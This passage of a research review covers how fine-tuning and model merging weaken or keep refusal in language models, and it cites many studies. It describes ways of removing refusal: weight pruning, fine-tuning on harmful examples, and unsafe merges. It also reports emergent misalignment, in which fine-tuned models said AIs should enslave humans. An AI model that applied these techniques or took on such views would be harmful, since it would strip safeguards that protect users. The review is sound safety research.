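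Far from the original weights, the keyword search has the opposite fault. It counted the gibberish that Llama 2 produced at α = ±0.5 as successful attacks. But refusal failed while the model could still write coherently. At α = −0.25, it solved a simple sum correctly and then wrote guidelines for spreading computer viruses. At +0.25, it still refused the virus request but got the sum wrong. Perplexity stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction, and a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text produced a similar basin, so the sharp fall is not just an artefact of the keyword search.

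In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as for safety. Peng and colleagues had believed the basin was unique to safety, because scores on three knowledge tests changed gradually along the same kind of path. The later paper also confirmed that larger models have wider basins. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, but in an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model it was much narrower.

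The flat floor appears when each answer is scored as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. Measures based on the model's probabilities change smoothly over the same distances, as we would expect if thresholds produced the floor. Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds are not the whole explanation, because the wording of answers often changed inside the basin while the final answer stayed correct. Thresholds could still explain this if the few words that settle the answer have wide margins and the rest have narrow ones.

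Their more important finding is that the effect of a weight change depends on its direction. For Qwen2.5 7B, they found with 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of random directions left the AdvBench score intact when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. That is five times the largest change that Yu and colleagues found typical of ordinary fine-tuning. But when they searched for the most damaging direction, the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability they measured. Real fine-tuning fell in between. An official update of the model behaved like a random move, while training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, left a narrower basin. Ten steps of training on harmful examples broke refusal quickly but left mathematics and coding intact.

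The distance that weights move is a poor guide to how refusal will change. In the two Gemma models that Choudhary and colleagues merged, the parents' weights differed by at most about 1.6 per cent of their length in any layer, as estimated from cosine similarity. Most of that difference came from one parent's refusal training, which had roughly tripled its refusal rate on jailbreaks. A random change of the same size would probably have had no effect.

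Chen and colleagues do prove a guarantee that holds in every direction. Let p be a model's average safety score when random noise of standard deviation σ disturbs each weight. After any change Δθ to the weights, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the whole change. For Qwen2.5 7B they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guarantee then falls to 50 per cent at a length of 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.004. Four weights that each move by 0.002 use that up, and a merge moves billions. Chen and colleagues themselves call the bound loose, and for merging it is too loose to be useful.

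### Moving along the safety update

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied the one direction that matters most, which is the safety update itself. They worked mainly with small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combines a task with a subject, so that "design" with "bicycle" is safe and "design" with "bomb" is not. Safety fine-tuning taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a special empty token. If ΔW is the change this made to a weight matrix W, then for an incoming activation a the interpolated layer computes

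(W + αΔW)a = Wa + αΔWa

For safe inputs, ΔWa was close to zero, so changing α hardly affects them. For unsafe inputs, it was much larger and grew in proportion to α. This partly supports the linear margin in the illustration within a single layer, although later layers can still make the result nonlinear.

As α rose from 0 to 1, the activations of safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart. Raising α above 1 strengthened refusal further. With the weakest of the three training methods, this made the model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs. Jailbreaks had succeeded against the original update because their activations resembled those of safe inputs, so ΔW barely affected them.

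On this account, a developer could turn refusal up or down with little harm to other abilities. Jain and colleagues checked several of their findings on Llama 2 and Llama 3, including the separation of safe and unsafe activations. They also found that ΔW pointed mostly away from the main directions of the original weights. A later paper, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), compares full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common kind of adapter. It reports that the similarity between the weight changes from safety training and the model's original directions was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. How neatly safety separates from the rest of a model may therefore depend on how its developer trained it.

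### Does safety have its own part of weight space?

If refusal depends on a separate part of the weights, a developer could merge in new skills and leave that part alone. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight of Llama 2 chat models by the product of its value and the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They did this once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary use.

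Setting the remaining weights, less than 3 per cent of the total, to zero raised the attack success rate to nearly 100 per cent. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. A second method split each weight matrix into components and removed those that mattered for safety and were at right angles to those that mattered for ordinary use. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 components was enough to break refusal.

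When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction step and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the most important safety component of each matrix lowered it to 0.38. The weights that matter most for refusal evidently also support general abilities, and the separable part is what remains after excluding those shared weights.

Freezing the identified weights did not protect refusal either. Wei and colleagues froze the top-ranked safety weights and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary examples. Even with 67 per cent of all weights frozen, the attack success rate reached 89 per cent, compared with 94 per cent with none frozen. Changes to the unfrozen weights were apparently enough to bypass the frozen ones. A merge that leaves a "safety region" untouched could fail in the same way, because changes elsewhere alter the activations that reach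 it.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* uses a better control and strengthens the case for some separation. Pruning weights chosen for their role in harmful answers sharply reduced harmfulness, while pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. But the chosen weights help the model produce harmful content, which is a different function from refusing it.

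Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the whole idea. A subspace here is the set of all moves that combine a few chosen directions. They took the difference between an aligned model and its base, found the directions that account for most of it, and used these as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful answers and split each new update Δ into two parts:

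Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

The first part lies inside the candidate subspace and the second at right angles to it. These tests used five Llama and Qwen models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters.

About the same share of the harmful and mathematical updates lay inside the candidate subspace, and random subspaces of the same size captured as much. A subspace specific to safety should have contained a larger share of the harmful update. The candidate directions still had a stronger effect on behaviour than random ones. Keeping only the part of an update inside them preserved more mathematical skill than a random subspace did, and also more harmfulness.

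The next test mixed 20 per cent harmful examples into the mathematics data. Removing the candidate directions from the resulting update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. It reduced skill more than removing random directions did, with no clear advantage in reducing harmfulness. This is the paper's strongest evidence against the idea that a developer can filter the harm out of a merge.

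The subspace comparisons are weaker evidence. Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than harmful updates did with alignment. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces, and concluded that safety is not linearly separable. But two groups can share a subspace and still be easy to separate. If every harmful prompt sits at +1 on a line and every harmless one at −1, both groups span the same line, but a cut at zero separates them. The overlap is therefore compatible with the clusters that Jain and colleagues observed.

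The two sides also tested different things, so they can both be right. Wei and colleagues showed that a small set of weights is necessary for refusal in Llama 2, after excluding weights that other abilities also use. Ponkshe and colleagues showed that the largest directions of an alignment update are mostly shared with other abilities. The second finding matters more for merging, because a merge scales or trims whole updates, and the large shared directions dominate those updates. It also raises doubts about methods that try to preserve refusal by projecting other changes away from a safety subspace. One of these, *SafeAnchor* (2026), re-estimates the subspace after each round of training because the sensitive directions may shift.

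### Curvature and the fourth-power law

A shifting subspace is central to Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, who ask why training on harmless data weakens refusal at all. They measure safety by the probability a model gives to ideal responses, and assume that the safety-trained model θ* is already optimal on this measure. For a small change Δθ, the loss of safety is then approximately

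Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly the model's output probabilities react to a move in each direction. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of F in the models they tested, so safety is very sensitive to those directions and nearly indifferent to the rest.

A random change to a model's weights would almost always move them very little along the directions to which refusal is sensitive. With n weights and d sensitive directions, the expected share of the change's squared length along those directions is d/n, or about one part in 70 million for 100 directions in a 7-billion-parameter model. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal, which would not be expected if it changed the weights in a random direction.

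Their explanation is that training follows a curved path. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and ∇g the matrix of its rates of change. After a short training time t,

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + O(t³)

If g is almost at right angles to the sensitive subspace, the first term contributes almost nothing there. The second term can still point into the subspace, because the gradient turns as the weights move. The sensitive part of the displacement then grows with t². The loss of safety depends on the square of that part, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Because the model's answers also depend on a threshold, a smooth decline in probability could look like a sudden collapse.

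The derivation holds only for short training times and only if curvature pushes the path towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call collapse inevitable under that condition, but they did not measure the push because doing so takes too much computation for models of this size. Their experiments suggest that it varies a great deal. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, a small Qwen model went from 1.24 to 3.63 after LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems, while a Llama model went from 1.11 to 1.10 after the same training.

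They also computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, for finished models, using a compressed version of the weights. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did not, but with LoRA it failed to do so.

Merging has no training time, so the fourth-power law does not carry over directly. The quadratic formula does, as long as the move is small. Suppose only one parent has safety training. If its task vector is τ_S and the specialist's is τ_C, a plain average differs from the safe parent by

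Δθ = ½(τ_C − τ_S)

The −½τ_S term in this move almost certainly changes the weights along the sensitive directions, because moving along τ_S produced the refusals. This problem remains even if the specialist's task vector is at right angles to τ_S.

Refusal should survive merging much better when every specialist started from an assistant that already refused. Mixing one specialist back into that assistant with a mixing coefficient of λ moves the weights by Δθ = λτ_C, and the predicted loss of safety is λ² times the specialist's own. At λ = 0.5, the merged model should lose a quarter as much safety as the specialist did. Whether it still refuses depends on how much safety margin the assistant had.

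### A fault near the output

Guo and colleagues locate the damage more narrowly, in the model's last layers. They argue that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but these layers no longer produce a refusal in response. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training and then fine-tuned them on ordinary Alpaca examples. The table covers the versions trained on 256 extra safety examples, which had an attack success rate of zero before the Alpaca fine-tuning. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

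| Model and training | Attack success after 100 examples | Attack success after 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, LoRA | 24.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, all weights | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 0.1% | 21.2% | 74.0% | 74.1% |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as limited. That description fits Qwen better than Llama, which lost 14 points on MMLU. Even when they picked the 100 new examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the Llama model answered 54 to 62 per cent of harmful requests, so the collapse did not require such conflict. By analogy, a merge may lose refusal even if its parents' task vectors seldom conflict.

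To locate the fault, they measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of F within each block of weights. After 100 examples, sharpness for refusals in the last layer's MLP output weights had risen by a factor of 11.2. In a model trained on a science quiz, sharpness for that quiz rose by a factor of only 1.2. They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, and the state after the final layer restored 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin. This is weak evidence about where the fault began, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits come after that layer, so its state almost determines the margin in any case.

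The repair experiments are better evidence that the models could still recognise harmful requests. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate of the Llama model in the table from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent with no further training. Training on ten safety examples returned the rate to zero after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. A model that had lost its concept of a harmful request would be unlikely to recover so easily.

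If this account holds for merging, a merged model that stops refusing should often still label harmful requests correctly, and a few safety examples should restore its refusals. Specialists trained briefly with LoRA should do less damage than fully fine-tuned ones. Keeping the safe parent's last MLP layers should help more than keeping its middle ones, although the transplants by Zong and colleagues suggest that refusal comes mainly from the middle of the network. Under the quadratic formula, the damage depends on how far the merge moves the weights along sensitive directions, regardless of which layers those directions are in.

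## Refusal in models made by averaging

How much refusal survives averaging depends mainly on how many parent models refuse and how the developer chooses the mixing weights. When all the parents refuse, merged models have so far kept refusing plain harmful requests. When only some parents refuse, the merged model can be almost as safe as the safest parent or less safe than the least safe one.

### Safe and unsafe parents

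Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) describe *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* as the first study of the question. They merged general assistants that refuse most harmful requests with specialists that often answer them. They paired Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model, and Mistral 7B Instruct with MAmmoTH2, a model for science and mathematics. A third merge added WizardMath, a mathematics model, to the Mistral pair.

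Each model answered 1,733 unsafe prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, and the classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The score is the percentage of answers labelled safe, which is 100 minus the attack success rate. Hammoud and colleagues treat these answers as refusals, but a vague or off-topic answer can also be labelled safe, so the score can be higher than the true refusal rate.

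They chose the mixing weights with a grid search and two versions of an evolutionary search. The grid search tried a short list of weights and trimming levels and kept the merge with the best accuracy in the specialist's field. The evolutionary search tried random sets of weights, scored each merge on example answers, and then sampled new weights close to the best ones. One version used examples only from the specialist's field, and the other added refusals of harmful requests.

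| Parents and their scores | Basis for the mixing weights | TIES | DARE-TIES | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 97.9, OpenBioLLM 48.3 | Grid search | 89.3 | 89.3 | 82.3 |
| | Domain examples | 79.8 | 80.1 | 86.0 |
| | Domain examples and refusals | 96.0 | 96.1 | 90.7 |
| Mistral 91.5, MAmmoTH2 64.8 | Grid search | 72.7 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| | Domain examples | 61.6 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| | Domain examples and refusals | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
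| Mistral 91.6, WizardMath 80.0, MAmmoTH2 65.0 | Grid search | 76.5 | 72.8 | – |
| | Domain examples | 49.1 | 48.3 | – |
| | Domain examples and refusals | 76.6 | 81.1 | – |

With TIES, the Llama pair scored 79.8 when the search used only biomedical examples and 96.0 when it also used refusals. Adding refusals did not reduce accuracy on biomedical questions, which was 73.2 per cent without them and 73.6 per cent with them. Both merges beat the specialist's 71.8 per cent.

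The 16-point gap overstates what refusal data contribute, because the domain-only search was a weak baseline. Grid search reached 89.3 without any refusal data, and its biomedical accuracy was also higher, at 74.1. The models themselves had written the biomedical questions used in the search. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced these with real exam questions, the domain-only merge rose from 79.8 to 89.7. About ten of the 16 points therefore came from the quality of the domain questions.

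Tuning on domain examples damages safety, plausibly because the target answers come from the specialist, which is the unsafe parent in these experiments. The search therefore favours merges that write like the specialist, and the score does not penalise a merge for answering a harmful request.

### Less safe than every parent

Most strikingly, the three-parent TIES merge scored 49.1, below any weighted average of its parents' scores (91.6, 80.0 and 65.0). The DARE-TIES version did slightly worse, at 48.3. The effect was milder for the Mistral pair, where two of the domain-only merges scored a few points below MAmmoTH2.

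Hammoud and colleagues also saw this outside the lab, in a merge of seven Mistral models that someone had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The merge had more than 3,000 downloads by June 2024. It scored 53.0, lower than any of its parents, which ranged from 61.8 to 93.0 and averaged 77.5.

So merging does not simply average behaviour. One possible explanation is that the merge may not be an average even of the weights. Hammoud and colleagues use the safe assistant as the base and add the specialists' differences from it. With two specialists, the sum rearranges to

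θ_merged = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) θ_assistant + λ₁ θ₁ + λ₂ θ₂

If both mixing weights are 0.8, the assistant's own coefficient is −0.6. The merge then lies beyond the specialists, on the far side from the assistant, so it is likely to be even worse than the specialists at whatever the assistant does better. The grid search included a weight of 1 for both specialists, which would make the coefficient −1. TIES averages the surviving entries instead of adding them, so the formula describes it only roughly.

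A merge can also refuse less often than any of its parents when every coefficient is positive. For example, three parents might each refuse two of three harmful prompts with a refusal margin of +1 and answer the remaining one, different for each parent, with a margin of −4. If margins average along with the weights, the merge has a margin of (1 + 1 − 4)/3, or about −0.67, on all three prompts and refuses none. Parents that answer different harmful requests by wide margins could therefore produce a very unsafe merge. No experiment has tested either explanation on these models.

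Whatever the cause, the score depended heavily on the mixing weights. A grid search over weights for the same three parents gave a TIES merge that scored 76.5, 27 points higher than before and close to the parents' average of 78.9. It was also more accurate on science questions. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is therefore a little too strong, since poorly chosen weights did more damage here than including MAmmoTH2 did.

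### Adding refusals to the search

The remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose is to treat refusal as one more skill for the search to maximise. They first had an uncensored model write harmful questions. All the parents answered them, Llama Guard 2 picked out the refusals, and the researchers kept one refusal per question at random. They dropped any question that no parent had refused. For the domain examples, each specialist wrote questions in its own field and answered them. The search then looked for the mixing weights with the lowest combined loss,

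L = L_refusal + α L_domain

where α sets how much the domain examples count.

They settled on an α of 0.3. At 1, the Llama pair's safety score dropped to 88.9 while its biomedical accuracy stayed about the same. At 0, where the search used only refusals, accuracy was still competitive. The search can only combine existing parent models, so most of the combinations it tries will probably keep some of the specialist's knowledge.

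Each search took only about 45 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors, and 200 examples of each kind worked about as well as 1,000. The scores for 200, 500 and 1,000 examples were 95.6, 93.0 and 96.0. The dip at 500 suggests that differences of two or three points between merges may be noise.

How much safety the search over mixing weights recovers varies greatly with the parent models. On a scale where the unsafe parent scores 0 and the safe parent 100, the TIES merge scores 96 for the Llama pair but only 50 for the Mistral pair. The tuned Mistral merge still gave harmful answers to about one in five unsafe prompts, compared with one in twelve for Mistral itself. The search cannot succeed if no set of mixing weights keeps both refusal and the specialist's skill.

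Hammoud and colleagues' method requires at least one parent that refuses reliably, and all parents must share an architecture and a chat template. They used Llama Guard 2 both to select the refusals for tuning and to score the finished merges, so the search may have overfitted to that classifier. They also did not measure how often the merges complied with harmless requests, so the safer merges may have refused more of them. Training or editing the merged model can restore safety that no choice of mixing weights recovers.

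### Parents that all refuse

Averaging is much less risky when every parent is safe. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, separately on five ordinary datasets of instructions, mathematics and code. For each original model, they then merged all ten possible pairs of fine-tuned versions by adding task vectors. Plain harmful requests had an attack success rate of 0.0 per cent on the merges from all six original models.

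This fits Springer and colleagues' quadratic formula, which predicts little loss of safety when every specialist starts from an assistant that already refuses and has not moved far along the sensitive directions. The second condition matters. Zhe and colleagues found that their specialists were still safe before merging, whereas Guo and colleagues broke a Llama model's refusals with 100 ordinary examples. A score of zero also doesn't show whether the merges had become easier to push into answering. Zhe and colleagues show that merges can inherit weaknesses from their shared base that attackers exploit. An attacker can also build parent models that are each benign but produce an unsafe merge.

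*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests models that start below a perfect score, which leaves more room for change. The researchers trained five models from Llama 3 8B Instruct and five from Mistral 7B Instruct. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Each model in a group of five learned from preferences about a different quality, or pair of qualities, among helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers then merged each group in 13 ways.

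They measured safety with the Salad-Bench benchmark and needless refusal with OR-Bench. Higher scores are better on both, so a high OR-Bench score means the model seldom refuses harmless prompts.

| | Llama, Salad-Bench | Llama, OR-Bench | Mistral, Salad-Bench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Five parents | 89.8 to 92.4 | 22.0 to 58.9 | 74.8 to 85.4 | 60.8 to 86.1 |
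| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| All 13 merges | 88.0 to 92.2 | 28.3 to 70.0 | 80.1 to 84.4 | 70.9 to 84.3 |
| Joint training on all the data | 92.1 | 35.4 to 50.1 | 81.1 to 81.9 | 73.0 to 75.6 |

No merge was much less safe than its least safe parent. The worst Llama merge scored about two points lower, and every Mistral merge scored at least five points higher. Plain averaging was also about as safe as training a single model on all the preference data, which is the natural alternative for a developer who has the data.

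The merges differed far more in how they treated harmless prompts than harmful ones. Scores for the Llama merges varied by about four points on Salad-Bench and by more than 40 on OR-Bench, where four merges did better than any parent. Those four had safety scores between 88.0 and 91.4, so they gave up little or no safety. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would think the 13 merges were nearly the same, although some refused more than twice as many harmless requests as others.

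### A refusal specialist and a harm grader

In a third kind of merge, one parent model contributes refusal and the others contribute different skills. Choudhary and colleagues studied this with the two Gemma 3 1B models described earlier, one trained to refuse jailbreaks and the other to grade how harmful a medical prompt is. The refusal parent was trained on nearly 262,000 examples and the grading parent on about 9,000. To test whether this imbalance explained the result, the researchers retrained the refusal parent on 9,000 examples and repeated every merge with equal mixing weights.

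| Model | Grading, full data | Jailbreaks refused, full data | Benign compliance, full data | Grading, matched data | Jailbreaks refused, matched data | Benign compliance, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Linear | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
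| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

With the full data, every merging method kept between 88 and 95 per cent of the refusal behaviour but at most 16 per cent of the grading ability. The merged models also inherited the refusal parent's tendency to refuse harmless prompts. Models merged with TIES and DARE-TIES refused more than a quarter of these prompts, compared with 7 per cent for the base model.

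Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal parent's task vector, which was four to five times as long as the grading parent's and nearly at right angles to it. The rerun supports this explanation only in part. Cutting the data reduced the share of refusal updates larger than 0.002 about fortyfold, so grading should have recovered if size were all that mattered. Instead, it dropped slightly under linear merging, SLERP and TIES. Only DARE-TIES behaved as the explanation predicts, with its grading score rising to 20.0 and its refusal rate falling to 29.2, almost exactly the base model's rate.

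The failure to recover makes sense for linear merging, because an equal merge halves the grading vector whatever the other parent is. If half of that vector is too little to make the model reply with a grade, shrinking the refusal vector will not help. Adding half the grading vector to the base model without the refusal vector would test this directly, but Choudhary and colleagues do not report such a merge.

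The rerun also changed two things at once, because the refusal parent with less training refused fewer jailbreaks even before merging (77.0 per cent, down from 88.0). Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rescaling the two full-data vectors to equal length as a cleaner test. The count of large entries measures the vector's length only indirectly. Because DARE deletes entries at random, another draw might have given a smaller reversal.

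They also searched the parent and merged models for the smallest set of attention heads that each needed to keep its performance. The grading parent needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refusal parent needed 63, with 46 in common. The linear merge still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusal parent needed, compared with 13 of the 30 that only the grading parent needed. Merging seems to have selectively destroyed the grading circuitry.

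However, the SLERP merge has practically the same weights as the linear one and behaves the same way, yet the search found 20 of the 30 grading heads still necessary there. Such a large difference suggests that the head counts are noisy, and Choudhary and colleagues describe each set as one valid solution among several. Their more reliable finding is that every merge kept about half or more of the grading parent's necessary heads and still could not grade, so a head can stay important even when its weights no longer do what they did in the parent.

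### One safety specialist among five

Developers often want to merge more than two skills. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a standard way to test this. They fine-tuned eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, into specialists in instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. They then compared eight merging methods, measuring safety by refusals on three sets of harmful prompts and by accuracy on XSTest.

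Their headline score is a poor guide to refusal, however. It divides the merged model's performance in each field by the specialist's and averages the five ratios:

score = (1/5) Σ merged_i / specialist_i

A merge that kept all of the other four skills but only half of its safety score would get 0.90. The formula also does not subtract the base model's performance, so a high safety ratio may partly reflect refusals that the four instruction-tuned starting models already had.

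Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, used the same five fields and reported refusal separately. They trained specialists from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, using LoRA adapters. For each specialist, they found the training time that gave the lowest loss on held-out examples, which is where developers normally stop. They then saved versions trained for 0.25 to 5 times that long, and merged specialists trained for the same multiple of their own best time.

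The table gives the refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. For each model size, the first figure is for specialists at the usual stopping point, and the second is the highest rate at any duration, with that duration in brackets. Greedy soup adds specialists one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the merge's score on held-out examples.

| Method | 0.8B, usual | 0.8B, highest | 2B, usual | 2B, highest | 4B, usual | 4B, highest |
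|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 7.0 | 8.5 (2×) | 12.5 | 12.5 (1×) | 25.5 | 25.5 (1×) |
| Task vectors added | 9.0 | 10.0 (2×) | 30.0 | 30.5 (3×) | 42.0 | 50.0 (3×) |
| TIES | 20.0 | 24.0 (1.5×) | 36.0 | 36.0 (1×) | 53.5 | 68.5 (3×) |
| DARE-TIES | 19.0 | 23.5 (1.5×) | 37.5 | 45.5 (5×) | 53.5 | 61.5 (5×) |
| Greedy soup | 6.0 | 9.0 (2×) | 12.5 | 12.5 (1×) | 23.0 | 23.0 (1×) |

At the usual stopping point, the 4B model refused about twice as often after TIES as after simple averaging. A likely reason is that simple averaging dilutes the safety vector, which has a mixing weight of one fifth when five specialists are averaged. TIES avoids much of this dilution, so an entry that matters only for safety can stay closer to full strength.

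Larger models refused more under every method, but even the best merge of the 4B model answered or evaded about three in ten requests. These results are much weaker than those from Yang's or Zhe's merges, where every parent began as a refusing assistant and stayed safe.

Kozodoi and colleagues recommend training specialists past the usual stopping point when merging them with TIES or DARE-TIES, but in their results this only sometimes increased refusal. With TIES, longer training raised the 4B model's refusal rate from 53.5 to 68.5 per cent, while the same increase in training lowered the 2B model's rate from 36.0 to 16.5 per cent. With simple averaging, long training clearly reduced refusal, and the 4B merge refused only 6.0 per cent of requests when its specialists were trained for five times the usual duration.

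Small differences in the table mean little. Every rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests the test used 200 prompts. With that many prompts, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points. The researchers also used only one random seed for DARE-TIES and greedy soup.

A developer who chose a merged model for its other skills would often pick one that refuses less. For the 4B model at the usual stopping point, average accuracy in the four other fields was 58.2 per cent for added task vectors, 56.3 for greedy soup and 51.1 for TIES, but greedy soup refused less than half as often as TIES. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that greedy soup may drop the safety specialist when including it lowers accuracy. The evolutionary search of Hammoud and colleagues had the same weakness when it used only domain examples.

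The loss barrier was again a poor predictor of falling refusal rates. Kozodoi and colleagues measured it between pairs of specialists. It grew with training but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the usual duration, and they conclude that the specialists were still in the same loss basin. Over the same training period, the refusal rate of the simple 4B average dropped by about three quarters.

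The study does not report refusal rates for the original Qwen models or for the safety specialist alone, so it is impossible to calculate how much refusal behaviour survived merging. A merged model that refuses half of the requests may have kept most of what the safety specialist learned, or it may have lost refusals that the original model already had. The researchers also did not test harmless prompts, so some of the higher refusal rates could reflect a general reluctance to answer.

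### Merging in a deployed model

Most of this evidence comes from small open models that researchers merged for a test. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a commercial model with 111 billion parameters that was trained with merging as a central step. The company trained six specialists from one instruction-following model, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering from retrieved sources. It merged them, used preference data and reinforcement learning to train six new specialists from the merged model, and then merged those.

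Both merges were weighted averages, and staff found the weights by manual search. SLERP and task vectors brought no significant improvement. Raising a specialist's weight usually strengthened its own field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict. To find specialists that damaged the others, the company left out one specialist at a time when merging. It also gave each specialist a little training data from the other fields. It found that keeping the specialists consistent mattered more than making each one as strong as possible.

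On average, the merge performed only 1.8 per cent worse than the specialists. Large changes in the mixing weights typically moved performance in a field by 2 or 3 per cent, and very few candidate merges failed badly at anything. Performance was far less stable in the three-parent Mistral merge, which had a 27-point swing. Size may be part of the reason, but Cohere also controlled how every parent was trained, whereas Hammoud and colleagues used public models that had already been trained.

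The 1.8 per cent is an average over many measures, so it has the same drawback as the *MergeBench* score. Cohere reports that general ability and answering from sources were preserved best and code worst, but does not discuss the safety specialist's losses separately. The finished model responded safely to 70.4 per cent of Cohere's harmful test prompts, the third-highest rate among the nine large models compared. It needlessly refused only 1.1 per cent of the XSTest prompts.

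Those results cannot show how well refusal survived the merges, because Cohere gave the merged model a final round of training before testing it. This "polishing" phase used high-quality example answers, preference data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Cohere, it had the biggest effect of any stage on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. Cohere also found that a few fine-tuning steps at a low learning rate restored many of a merged model's skills to the specialists' level or above. Guo and colleagues saw a similarly quick recovery when ten safety examples restored refusals after harmless fine-tuning, although Cohere's polishing was far more extensive.

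## Behaviours that were never a training target: emergent misalignment in merged models

Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, but fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. Merging may pass that behaviour on to the new model or remove it.

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a behaviour that was never a training target. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The fine-tuned models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a refusal test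 would not detect the misalignment.

Other researchers then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets led to misalignment in up to 40 per cent of answers, and that the effect appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers who trained these models released some of them, and Zhou and Rodolà used four to study how merging affects the broad misalignment and the narrow harm that came with it.

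### The design

The four models are versions of Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned once on bad medical advice and once on risky financial advice. Each consists of a LoRA adapter on a frozen base model. Zhou and Rodolà merged only the adapters:

ΔW_merged = (1 − λ) ΔW_misaligned + λ ΔW_partner

Here λ is the partner's mixing weight. Before merging, they rescaled the partner in every module to match the norm of the misaligned adapter (norm-matching). Otherwise a partner with a large norm could dominate the merge even at a small λ, and λ values would not be comparable across partners.

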